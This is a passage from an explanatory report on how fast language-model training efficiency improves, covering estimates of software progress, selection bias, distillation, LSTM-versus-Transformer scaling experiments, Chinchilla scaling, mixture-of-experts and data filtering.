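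The benchmark data show how much the answer depends on the way researchers divide up the credit. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025. Each of their methods for estimating k credits a different share of that rise to compute:

- If they estimate k from all models at once and ignore dates, compute gets credit for some of the algorithmic progress, because later models are both larger and better. This gives a 2.7-fold reduction in required compute a year.
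- If they estimate k within families that share a recipe, they avoid that error and get 6-fold.
- If they fit compute and date together in one regression, they get 20-fold, with an interval from 7-fold to 40-fold.

The family method is the most careful of the three because it compares models that differ only in scale, but it applies one value of k to recipes from every year. If newer recipes gain more from extra compute, k should rise over time. The 2025 paper notes that the yearly reduction might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but there were too few suitable models to check.

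The paper also roughly estimates progress at fixed training compute by grouping models that used about the same amount and measuring how capability rose within each group. The median increase was about 0.4 units a year, not far below the 0.55 at the frontier. Taken at face value, this means most of the improvement would have happened without larger training runs. But the groups contain only 3 to 10 models each, and the increases range from 0.1 to 1.6 units. The developers also had growing stocks of hardware for their experiments, which is one reason pairs of models trained with equal compute don't separate software progress from hardware growth either.

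### Better laboratories don't choose compute at random

Models of different sizes from the same year could help separate g from γ if size were unrelated to the quality of the developer's algorithms. But developers often choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort the 2024 estimate, which assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date.

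Whitfill simplifies the equation by considering only the amount of training data, D, and ignoring the size of the model:

ln L = constant − β × ln D − β_year × t − β × ε

L is the loss, β is the benefit of more data, and β_year is the improvement that comes with time. ε is how much better or worse a developer's algorithms are than that year's average. The rate of software progress is β_year/β. A researcher who fits the equation without ε will get the wrong rate if ε is correlated with D.

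The direction of the error depends on whether developers with better algorithms use more or less data. If they use more, their large training runs do especially well, and the regression attributes this to the data. It then overestimates β and attributes too little of the improvement to the passage of time, so the measured rate of software progress is too low. If they use less data, the measured rate is too high.

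Either correlation is plausible. A company with strong engineers may be good at both algorithms and collecting data. But a company with better algorithms might already have the leading product and see no need to scale up, while a competitor with weaker algorithms compensates with size. Some of Scher's critics think Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B are examples of this second pattern.

Whitfill used a simulation to see how large the error might be, with the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and an assumed true rate of 45% a year. The regression's estimate was only 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithmic quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, and Whitfill advises against taking them too seriously.

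The often-repeated claim that progress may be overstated ninefold comes from a separate comparison. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04, while other researchers had found about 0.37 in experiments that varied the amount of data and kept the algorithms the same. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by β, so using 0.37 makes the rate about nine times lower. If this applied to the whole estimate, a halving time of eight months would become six years.

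Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the formulas in the note's proof suggest that selection can't explain the whole gap. In those formulas, selection changes how the regression divides the yearly fall in loss between growing datasets and better algorithms, but doesn't change the total. If β were 0.37, dataset growth of about 12% a year would account for the entire fall. Training datasets grew much faster than that, so the correction, taken literally, would mean that algorithms got worse.

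The 2024 paper explains the low β differently. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and curves with quite different exponents look much the same over that range. Both explanations could be partly right. Whitfill's broader point doesn't depend on the factor of nine, since almost any estimate based on existing models has this selection problem. Researchers could avoid it by varying compute or algorithms in experiments, or by finding cases where a developer's compute changed for reasons unrelated to its algorithms.

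### Compute that nobody counts

The compute figures in these datasets usually cover only a model's own training run, which makes distillation look like a huge gain in efficiency. The 3% figure for DistilBERT leaves out the training of BERT, so anyone starting from scratch would need 103% of BERT's training compute. Epoch AI notes that synthetic data, or training examples generated by another model, often creates the same problem. The small model's developer benefits from the larger model's training, but the saving appears in the record as better software.

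Whether including distilled models is an error depends on the question. Scher includes them on purpose, because a group that wants to copy last year's best model can use any existing model it has access to, and someone else has already supplied the compute to train that larger model. But a company at the frontier with a fixed stock of hardware has to train the larger model on its own machines, so that compute should be counted. The forecast is also about the larger model's abilities.

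Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main 2025 estimate. Including them lowered the central rate from about 6-fold a year to about 5-fold. This small change is only weak evidence that distillation hardly matters, because companies often don't say whether they used it, and some models in the main dataset may have been distilled. The paper suggests that even a frontier model such as OpenAI's o3 might have learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5.

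The datasets also mostly omit compute used for training after pretraining. Scher believes this was less than a tenth of pretraining compute for the great majority of the models in the data, so the omission would make little difference. Grok 4 is an exception. If developers increase this share and the datasets still omit it, improvements that came from more compute will again look like better software.

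### What the agreement between estimates shows

A co-author of the 2024 paper, writing for Epoch AI, calls Whitfill's criticism potentially devastating but still thinks that software efficiency improves "several times per year", mainly because the results of different methods, each with its own weaknesses, are all consistent with rapid progress. Figures from AI companies also suggest rapid progress, as does a comparison of GPT-3 with a recent model trained on the same amount of compute. The co-author's best guess is about 10-fold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

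Another comparison looks even more consistent, although its three figures measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares figures that correspond to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 8 months is the 2024 estimate for pretraining. The 6 months is based on a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that progress is about 4-fold a year. The 7½ months comes from a study of what customers pay to use models, adjusted for competition and cheaper hardware.

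The estimates aren't fully independent. Staff at Epoch AI worked on both studies led by Ho, and Scher used Epoch AI's compute data. More importantly, agreement between methods is good evidence against an error in only one of them, but all these methods use models from a period when compute was growing quickly. If part of the gain came from scale, the estimates could all be right about past progress but wrong about how fast efficiency would improve with fixed hardware.

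The estimates also agree too loosely for forecasting takeoff. Rates of threefold and 57-fold a year correspond to 1.6 and 5.8 doublings. Since r is proportional to the number of doublings, choosing one rate over the other changes r by a factor of almost four, even before subtracting the part that came from growing compute. Estimating that part requires a value for γ, which researchers have tried to measure by training old and new algorithms at several scales.

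## Do the gains from new algorithms grow with training compute?

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their language models on the same web text, with the same tokenizer and tuning procedure, which avoids the selection problem that Whitfill described. The main weakness is that the experiments were small. The final ones took three days on eight V100s, Nvidia chips from 2017, so any conclusions about modern training runs are extrapolations.

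### Improvements tested one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with ablations, experiments that undo one component of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs. They used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and compared versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A model with that loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%, so these are very weak models.

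| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a layer's inputs | Rescaling its outputs | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Cosine or linear learning-rate schedule | Inverse-square-root schedule | Under 1.05× |

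An optimizer is the rule for adjusting parameters after each batch of text, and a learning-rate schedule sets the size of those adjustments over the training run. Position encoding gives the network information about word order. An activation function is the simple nonlinear formula that each layer applies to its numbers.

Earlier accounts of progress usually multiply the gains from individual changes together, but here that overstated the combined gain. Multiplying the results of single ablations gives a loss by a factor of 3.55 from undoing four post-2017 refinements at once, which produces the "Retro Transformer", but the measured loss was a factor of 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the single gains multiply to 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9. The team compares a single ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The result may be worse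 than the original Model T because the other parts suit a different engine, so the test exaggerates how much the new engine contributed.

However, the size of the shortfall depends on the method. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training curves instead gives 2.7 and 5.9, so the four refinements, at 2.7, fall only modestly short of the predicted 3.55.

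Some improvements are hard to test in tiny models, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough values from other studies: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts networks, up to 3-fold for better data and about 1.6-fold for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues estimate a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023, about 290 times as large.

### The LSTM and the Transformer

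If the gains are larger in bigger runs, the two numbers could both be right. To check, the team trained each type of model at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer. By the standard approximation, the largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. At each of 11 sizes they tried eight learning rates in short runs, then fitted a rule for choosing the rate. They subtracted a loss floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upwards:

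Modern Transformer: excess loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Setting these equal gives the compute-equivalent gain, now with its constant, where C_L is the LSTM's compute:

gain ≈ C_L^0.28 / 4,170

With these rounded coefficients, the gain is about 7 when the LSTM is trained with 10^16 FLOP and about 26 at 10^18. Extending the line to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for a typical notable model in 2023, gives a gain of about 365. At lower compute, the lines cross near 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice.

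There is a catch in the definition. This version of the gain starts from an LSTM with a given budget and asks how much less a Transformer would need to match it. But effective compute starts from the model a developer actually trains, which is now a Transformer, and asks how much more an LSTM would need. When the lines diverge, the answers differ:

| Compute budget | How much less a Transformer needs to match an LSTM with this budget | How much more an LSTM needs to match a Transformer with this budget |
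|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 7× | 15× |
| 10^18 FLOP | 26× | 91× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 365× | 3,600× |

The right-hand column is larger because a Transformer reaches a lower loss than an LSTM with the same compute, and the lines are further apart at lower losses. The values in that column grow as about C^0.39, or 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

That exponent estimates γ with the LSTM as the reference algorithm. In the earlier example, where measured progress is threefold a year, a γ of 0.39 implies progress of only about 1.7-fold a year at fixed training compute.

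The lines for AdamW and SGD were nearly parallel, like those for the Retro and modern Transformers.

### Kaplan scaling and Chinchilla scaling

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, a recipe known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Later work traced the 2020 result to small models and details of the experimental set-up.

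Gundlach and colleagues worked out the cost of the mistake mathematically, without training new models. They took Hoffmann's fitted law as the truth:

L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Under Kaplan's recipe, N grows as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, that means a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla recipe gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens for the same budget.

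To get the gain, they put Kaplan's N and D into the loss formula and calculate how much compute the Chinchilla recipe would need to reach the same loss. The result is

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) × C × (28,738 / C^0.2482 + 20.34 / C^0.0756)^6.512

The first term in the brackets is the loss from too small a model, and the second is the loss from too little text. Evaluating the formula gives a curve that first falls and then rises:

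| Compute under Kaplan's recipe | Gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 2.6× |
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18× |

The recipes coincide near 10^19 FLOP, so a test there would show no difference. In much larger runs the shortage of text dominates, and the gain grows roughly as the square root of compute. This assumes developers followed Kaplan's advice and then switched, which Gundlach and colleagues say is unclear for many models.

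### Adding up the gains

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the total gain over the LSTM comes to 3,360-fold. It has three parts:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer that follows Kaplan's recipe;
- 3.7-fold from switching to Chinchilla scaling;
- 2.6-fold from the scale-independent improvements, including 2-fold for mixture-of-experts.

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The first version of the paper gave a similar share for these changes and a total of 6,930-fold, the figure Gundlach and colleagues reported in their conference abstract.

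The 352 is close to the 365 calculated above only by coincidence. The 352 is for a Transformer with a worse scaling recipe, and it also seems to be based on the Transformer's budget, because on that basis the fits put the Retro Transformer about 1,400-fold ahead of the LSTM. That is close to 1,309-fold, the product of the total's first two factors.

The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain reported by Ho and colleagues. The difference could come from better data and tokenizers, many small improvements or errors in the exponents. But the total is much closer to 22,000 than the 76-fold gain measured in small models, which supports the idea that scale explains much of the gap between those two figures.

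Runs that stayed at 10^16 FLOP gained about 20-fold, or around 30% a year. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this is less than hardware improved over a similar period. The same inventions gave developers on the compute frontier a gain of thousands-fold.

Most of the gain at a small fixed budget also came from one change, the switch to Transformers. Working from the paper's first version, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 along the compute frontier with a 155-fold gain for runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP, and attributes almost all of the 155-fold gain to that switch. The current version allows a similar calculation for someone who already had a Transformer in 2017. At 10^18 FLOP, later refinements give about 1.3-fold, mixture-of-experts 2-fold and Chinchilla scaling 1.1-fold, for a total of less than 3-fold by 2023. Adding the uncertain estimates for data and tokenizers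 raises the total to about 14-fold, or 55% a year.

### Why the reference algorithm matters

Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts Transformers gained 63% a year against an LSTM just by getting larger. This follows from the diverging lines. Compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and the LSTM's disadvantage grows with compute C as roughly C^0.33 to C^0.39, depending on which Transformer it is compared with. Raising 4.1 to those powers gives growth of 59% to 73% a year. The team assumes that mixture-of-experts models have the same 2-fold gain over an ordinary Transformer at every scale, so growing compute adds nothing to that gain.

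Both measurements are correct. The LSTM comparison shows how much compute the field saved by inventing Transformers, while the other shows whether developers have found anything better than what they already use. If training runs stopped growing, the 63% would immediately fall to zero, even if research continued.

The paper's argument applies even if past trends continue. Efficiency could keep rising exponentially relative to an old algorithm, yet today's developers might get no benefit beyond what their larger training runs already give them. A forecast therefore needs to specify the algorithm used for comparison as well as the growth rate.

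### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The largest runs in the experiments used about 10^17 FLOP, and the main results are for 1.3 × 10^22, about five orders of magnitude higher. Small errors in the exponents therefore become large errors in the gain. The gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents is 0.026, and Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if it is 25% narrower or wider:

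| How they changed the LSTM's line | Total gain with a narrower gap | Total gain with a wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted around the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP | 485× | 35,860× |
| Changed the exponent but kept the coefficient of 39.7 | 17× | 2.16 million× |

The second row exaggerates the uncertainty. It keeps the coefficient fixed, which is the loss that the line predicts at a single FLOP. Changing the slope then tilts the line around a point 16 orders of magnitude from the data, so the line no longer fits the measurements. The first row keeps the line close to the data, but the highest total is still 74 times the lowest. In both rows, the scale-dependent changes account for most of the total.

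The statistical uncertainty of the fits is at most 0.001 for each exponent, much smaller than the change of 0.0065 in the test. The greater risk is that the LSTM was not as good as it could have been. The team checked for obvious problems and found that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones at every size, and that removing dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, cut the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. But very few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, while the field spent years learning to scale Transformers. With equally careful tuning, the LSTM's line might be steeper, which would narrow the gap.

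Optimizers show how the gains from a new algorithm can grow with training compute. Researchers long believed that SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until recent work with better settings reduced the gap. The team tried those settings and found a 1.67-fold gap, and also found that Transformers trained with SGD were nearly impossible to scale at batch sizes above 128.

The Transformer's exponent is also uncertain. The team's value of 0.093 agrees with a replication by other researchers, which found 0.092 to 0.106, but Hoffmann's data give 0.154. The 3,360-fold total combines two scaling laws with quite different slopes, because the team used Hoffmann's law for the Chinchilla scaling calculation and its own for the LSTM comparison.

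At 2017 compute levels, the team's method estimates a 77-fold gain from switching to Transformers, compared with the 60-fold gain Ho and colleagues attributed to the switch. This similarity makes the first one or two orders of magnitude of the extrapolation more credible, but most of the predicted gain lies beyond that range.

### Mixture-of-experts at larger scales

A mixture-of-experts network replaces some layers with many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have many more parameters without using more compute per token. Citing two studies, Forethought argues that the gain from this design is probably larger than the constant 2-fold gain that Gundlach's team assumed, and that it grows strongly with scale.

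In the earlier one, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They varied the size of the experts, the size of the model and the amount of training text. By their fitted law, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches an ordinary Transformer trained with 20 times as much, and the advantage passes 40-fold above 10^25 FLOP.

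A 2022 study by Clark and colleagues found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts networks disappears in very large models. Krajewski and colleagues found the opposite, and they attribute the disagreement to the amount of training text. Clark's team trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which is too little for the largest models, and short training hurts mixture-of-experts networks more. When the amount of text grows with the model, the advantage widens. The measured advantage of the same design can therefore grow or shrink with model size, depending on how researchers scale other factors, such as training text.

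Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. Most of their comparisons used between 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and the law they fitted predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP. They tested this prediction with a model that has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion for each token. After training on the same trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters, which needs about seven times as much compute. This tests the prediction close to the 2023 compute frontier, and the LSTM comparison has no such test. But both models trained on far more text than is optimal for their size, so the ordinary model might have needed less compute with a different balance of parameters and text.

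Both studies find that the gain from mixture-of-experts grows slowly with training compute (C). Under Krajewski's scaling law, the gain doubles over five orders of magnitude of compute, so it grows as about C^0.06. Tian's fitted coefficients appear to imply growth of roughly C^0.10 for the design that reaches a 7-fold gain, so its gain would be a little under 3-fold at 10^18 FLOP. The gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers grows faster, as C^0.39. Mixture-of-experts therefore seems to be a large improvement that depends moderately, rather than strongly, on scale.

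Replacing the assumed 2-fold gain with 7-fold would raise the 3,360-fold total to about 11,800-fold, and 20-fold would raise it to 33,600-fold, more than the 22,000-fold to be explained. Both totals are somewhat too high, because developers adopted the best versions of the design only after 2023, and the ablations suggest that gains don't multiply fully. The 20-fold figure is also doubtful because Krajewski's law may be too optimistic about large runs. The law has a loss floor of 0.47 and predicts a loss of 1.37 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the floors of 1.69 and 1.9 that Hoffmann's and Gundlach's teams used. Different text and tokenizers could account for some of the difference.

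### Direct tests of other improvements

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago had proposed a similar division before the LSTM experiments, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They call an improvement compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts in small models but helps greatly in large ones. From published results, they classified the Transformer (a 20- to 50-fold gain), mixture-of-experts (7- to 11-fold) and sparse attention (4.8- to 7-fold), which saves compute by relating each token to only some of the earlier ones, as compute-dependent. They classified rotary position encoding and layer normalization, with gains of about 1.7-fold each, as compute-independent.

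These numbers are rough. The lower estimate for the Transformer compares the 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP behind a Transformer translation system with the 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP behind an older one. The 11-fold figure for mixture-of-experts compares the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways. Josephson (2025), one of the Chicago researchers, used these numbers in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* to suggest that compute-dependent advances accounted for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That figure is a judgement, not the result of the kind of decomposition that produced the 88%.

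The team also trained small versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps:

| Improvement | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when the model is in use | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
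| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last two plus FlashAttention, a faster implementation of attention | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two supposedly compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model than in the smaller one, which Sanderson and colleagues take as support for their classification, but neither beat the baseline in the larger model. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so by the strict definition they were scale-dependent too.

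Two models that differ by a factor of about two are also too close together to establish a trend, and the runs were much shorter than the 600,000 steps of full training. The results for sparse attention in the larger model are inconsistent, too. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and the baseline reached 3.542, so the gain should be above 1 by the team's definition, but the reported gain is 0.96. The experiments are weak evidence for either type of scaling.

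### Do new architectures change the exponent?

Earlier research mostly found that the gains from new algorithms don't grow with training compute. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that, in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, changes of architecture and optimizer shift the learning curve without making it steeper. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found the same for machine translation, even when comparing a Transformer with a Transformer-LSTM hybrid. Both results concern how loss falls with more data, and the hybrid is not a pure LSTM, so they don't directly contradict the claim that Transformers and LSTMs respond differently to compute.

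The closest independent test comes from speech. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained LSTMs and Transformers at Amazon on up to 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next moments of sound. The LSTM did better at small sizes, but the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, with an exponent of 0.197 compared with 0.167 for the LSTM. Both losses approached the same lower limit.

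Speech also had an exponent gap, but it was smaller relative to the exponents. It implies a gain that grows as C^0.15, compared with C^0.28 in the language experiments. If the Transformer's advantage in language started at 7-fold at 10^16 FLOP and grew at the slower rate, it would reach only about 60-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 365-fold at the language rate. Speech and text could easily differ, but the comparison shows that the result depends heavily on the exact size of the gap.

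In a more recent paper, *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the exponents are fixed for current language models, and that details of the data and architecture change only the coefficients. They split the excess loss into three parts. One is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, another to the network's width (the length of the internal list of numbers for each token), and the third to its depth (the number of layers). When a developer balances training time, width and depth, the excess loss falls with training compute C as C^(−1/6). The theory fits published results for three families of Transformers, though Liu and Gore say it needs more verification.

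If they are right, most improvements to Transformers are scale-independent, which is consistent with the nearly parallel lines for the Retro and modern versions. Small changes in the coefficient can also be equivalent to large changes in compute. With an exponent of 1/6, cutting the coefficient by 10% is equivalent to using (1/0.9)^6, or about 1.9, times as much compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a similar account of some mixture-of-experts designs, in which adding experts mainly changes the constants.

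Liu and Gore didn't test LSTMs, and the theory doesn't rule out a different exponent for them. But Liu and Gore expect the fixed exponents to appear only in large, well-trained models, which is a problem for the extrapolation. Gundlach's exponent of 0.093 is far below 1/6 (0.167), so the tiny Transformers may not yet have reached their long-run slope. If the LSTM's slope would also change at larger sizes, the gap between the two architectures at 10^17 FLOP is a poor guide to the gap at 10^22. A direct test would need well-tuned LSTMs trained with at least a thousand times more compute.

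Data may affect the scaling exponent more than most architectural changes do. Bansal and colleagues found that filtering the training text or adding noise barely changed the exponent, but replacing human translations with machine-generated ones made it significantly worse. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text and left out reinforcement learning, so their 88% share doesn't show how far gains from better data or reinforcement learning depend on scale.

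## Do the gains from better data and reinforcement learning depend on scale too?

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If software had improved tenfold a year in between, the newer model's methods would be worth a million times as much compute, yet both models are Transformers and their designs don't differ that much. The article offers two explanations, that a few algorithms gain more in larger runs and that data has improved.

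Epoch AI credits the best argument for the importance of data to the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages, but they now use heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want their models to do well. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions. Part of that money buys reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model can practise and get a score.

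Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test whether the gains from better data depend on scale because they trained every model on the same text. They also left their borrowed 3-fold figure for data out of their totals because they considered it too uncertain. Pretraining loss is also a poor measure of data quality. A dataset that teaches a model to answer science questions may do little to improve its predictions of Wikipedia articles, which are part of what Ho and colleagues measured.

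### Old recipes on new data, new recipes on old data

A direct test is to train old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, with the same compute. An experiment published in September 2026 did this for pretraining, using one openly published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and covered architecture, optimizer and training settings. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and much more carefully filtered.

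The team trained combinations of these at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and looked for the best balance of model size and text each time. Loss isn't comparable between models that learned from different text, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. These are the gains at 10^19 FLOP:

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year (one standard deviation) |
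|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45–1.57) |
| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19–1.29) |
| Both | About 15× | 1.57× (1.49–1.65) |

The gain from data was about 3.2 times as large as the gain from recipes, or roughly two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. The team also compared all 49 combinations of recipe and collection at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. The sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, so they concluded that the two kinds of progress are mostly independent.

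The scores support that conclusion better than the compute savings do. Independent savings should multiply to 44-fold over six years, but the joint gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold. The gap may arise because the score doesn't rise with compute at the same rate for every combination. Noise could also contribute, since the team trained each of the 49 combinations only once.

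Unlike most published rates, the 1.57-fold figure measures progress at a fixed training budget. It is about half the usual estimate of 3-fold a year, or 41% on a logarithmic scale. It almost matches the 1.55-fold a year that follows from Gundlach's results at 10^18 FLOP once data and tokenizers are included. The match is partly luck, because the gain from data is 3-fold in that calculation and 12-fold in this experiment.

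The team gave several reasons why the split might look different in a frontier model. Much architectural research aims to make large runs possible by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, problems that don't arise in a 10^19-FLOP run. Techniques that save compute when people use the model, such as sharing parts of the attention calculation, don't show up as training gains. Small models also have little capacity to waste, so they benefit more from careful selection of text.

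The choice of benchmark matters as well. Models trained on The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. The team attributes this to how little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in English. A coding test would probably have favored different data.

### Filtering pays less in larger runs

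Filtering means discarding the less useful part of a text collection before training. It helps a small run because there is only enough compute to train on a fraction of the web anyway. A large enough run uses up the good text and must then either repeat it or train on worse text.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied training when compute is plentiful but text is limited. They took random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions, repeating the text for as long as that improved results. The strictest of their five filters kept about 2% of the tokens and the loosest about half. At low compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. At high compute, it gave the best results for models with at least 330 million parameters.

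Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order to a sample of 670 million tokens. Their 15-million-parameter model got worse, but their 330-million-parameter model ended up better than without the extra text, except when they added the most shuffled text. In that case, its loss was still falling when training stopped. Shuffled text still shows which words occur together, such as "Paris" and "France", and a large model can apparently learn from this without getting worse at modeling normal word order.

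The crossover moves to higher compute as the pool of text grows. With 670 million tokens, a billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text overtook one trained on a moderately filtered version after about one pass through the unfiltered text. With 10 billion tokens, it took about ten passes. Extending this pattern to an archive of 240 trillion tokens puts the crossover near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the paper's figure for the largest current pretraining runs. The archive is 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample tested, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The experiments also used only dense Transformers and no synthetic data. The paper predicts that filtering will stay important wherever compute is scarce.

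Filters may need loosening much earlier than that. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a team including Apple researchers trained more than 500 models with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and selected web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Their fitted curves favour keeping the top 3% of the text at 10^20 FLOP, 10% around 10^22 and 30% at 10^23. They summarised the trend as

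best percentage to keep ≈ 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25

Extrapolated, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, below today's frontier, but the team warns that another curve might fit better near 100%. Their starting data was also much cleaner than raw Common Crawl, so "no filtering" is less extreme here than in Mohri and colleagues' work.

Filtering still saves compute at larger scales, even though the best filter is looser. With the share of text retained fixed at 10%, the Apple team's method cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 compared with the best existing filters, and the saving persisted from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. Compared with no filtering, the average saving was 4.7-fold, ranging from 1.8-fold on one language-understanding test to 10.4-fold on a set of school science questions. Some of this gain is specific to the targeted benchmarks. The models that did best on those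 benchmarks did worse on 39 others than models trained with an ordinary filter.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, found that the ranking of ten filtering methods was also stable across four sizes of training run. Scores for models with about 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores for models with 7 billion, and at 3 billion parameters the correlation was 0.98. These correlations show that a good filter stays good at larger sizes, but not whether its advantage shrinks. Li and colleagues also gave larger runs proportionally larger pools of text, so no filter ran short of data. A company already training on the whole web has no larger pool to use.

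Their best collection still greatly reduced the compute needed in bigger runs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it used 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, a seventh of the compute used for Meta's Llama 2 of the same size, and scored 5 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The two models were about equal on an average of 22 simpler tasks. The Llama model was trained on a private mixture of text, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that gains from better data persist at a thousand times the scale of the 2026 experiment.

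For Transformers, γ, the exponent that links a gain to the size of the run, is positive, so growing runs make the measured rate of software progress at fixed compute too high. If the advantage of filtering shrinks as runs grow, its γ would be negative, and growing runs would hide some of the progress. A laboratory whose runs stayed the same size would then gain more from new filters than one would estimate from the historical record.

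### Could better data steepen the scaling curve?

Epoch AI raises the opposite possibility, that better data makes models gain more from extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that theorists often treat properties of the data as the main influence on the scaling exponent, and the earlier translation experiments showed that machine-generated text can worsen the exponent.

Attempts to make models worse on purpose also provide indirect evidence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers filtered the training data to weaken a model in a chosen subject. As compute increased, loss on that subject fell more slowly than in models trained on unfiltered data, with a smaller exponent, so the gap between them widened with scale.

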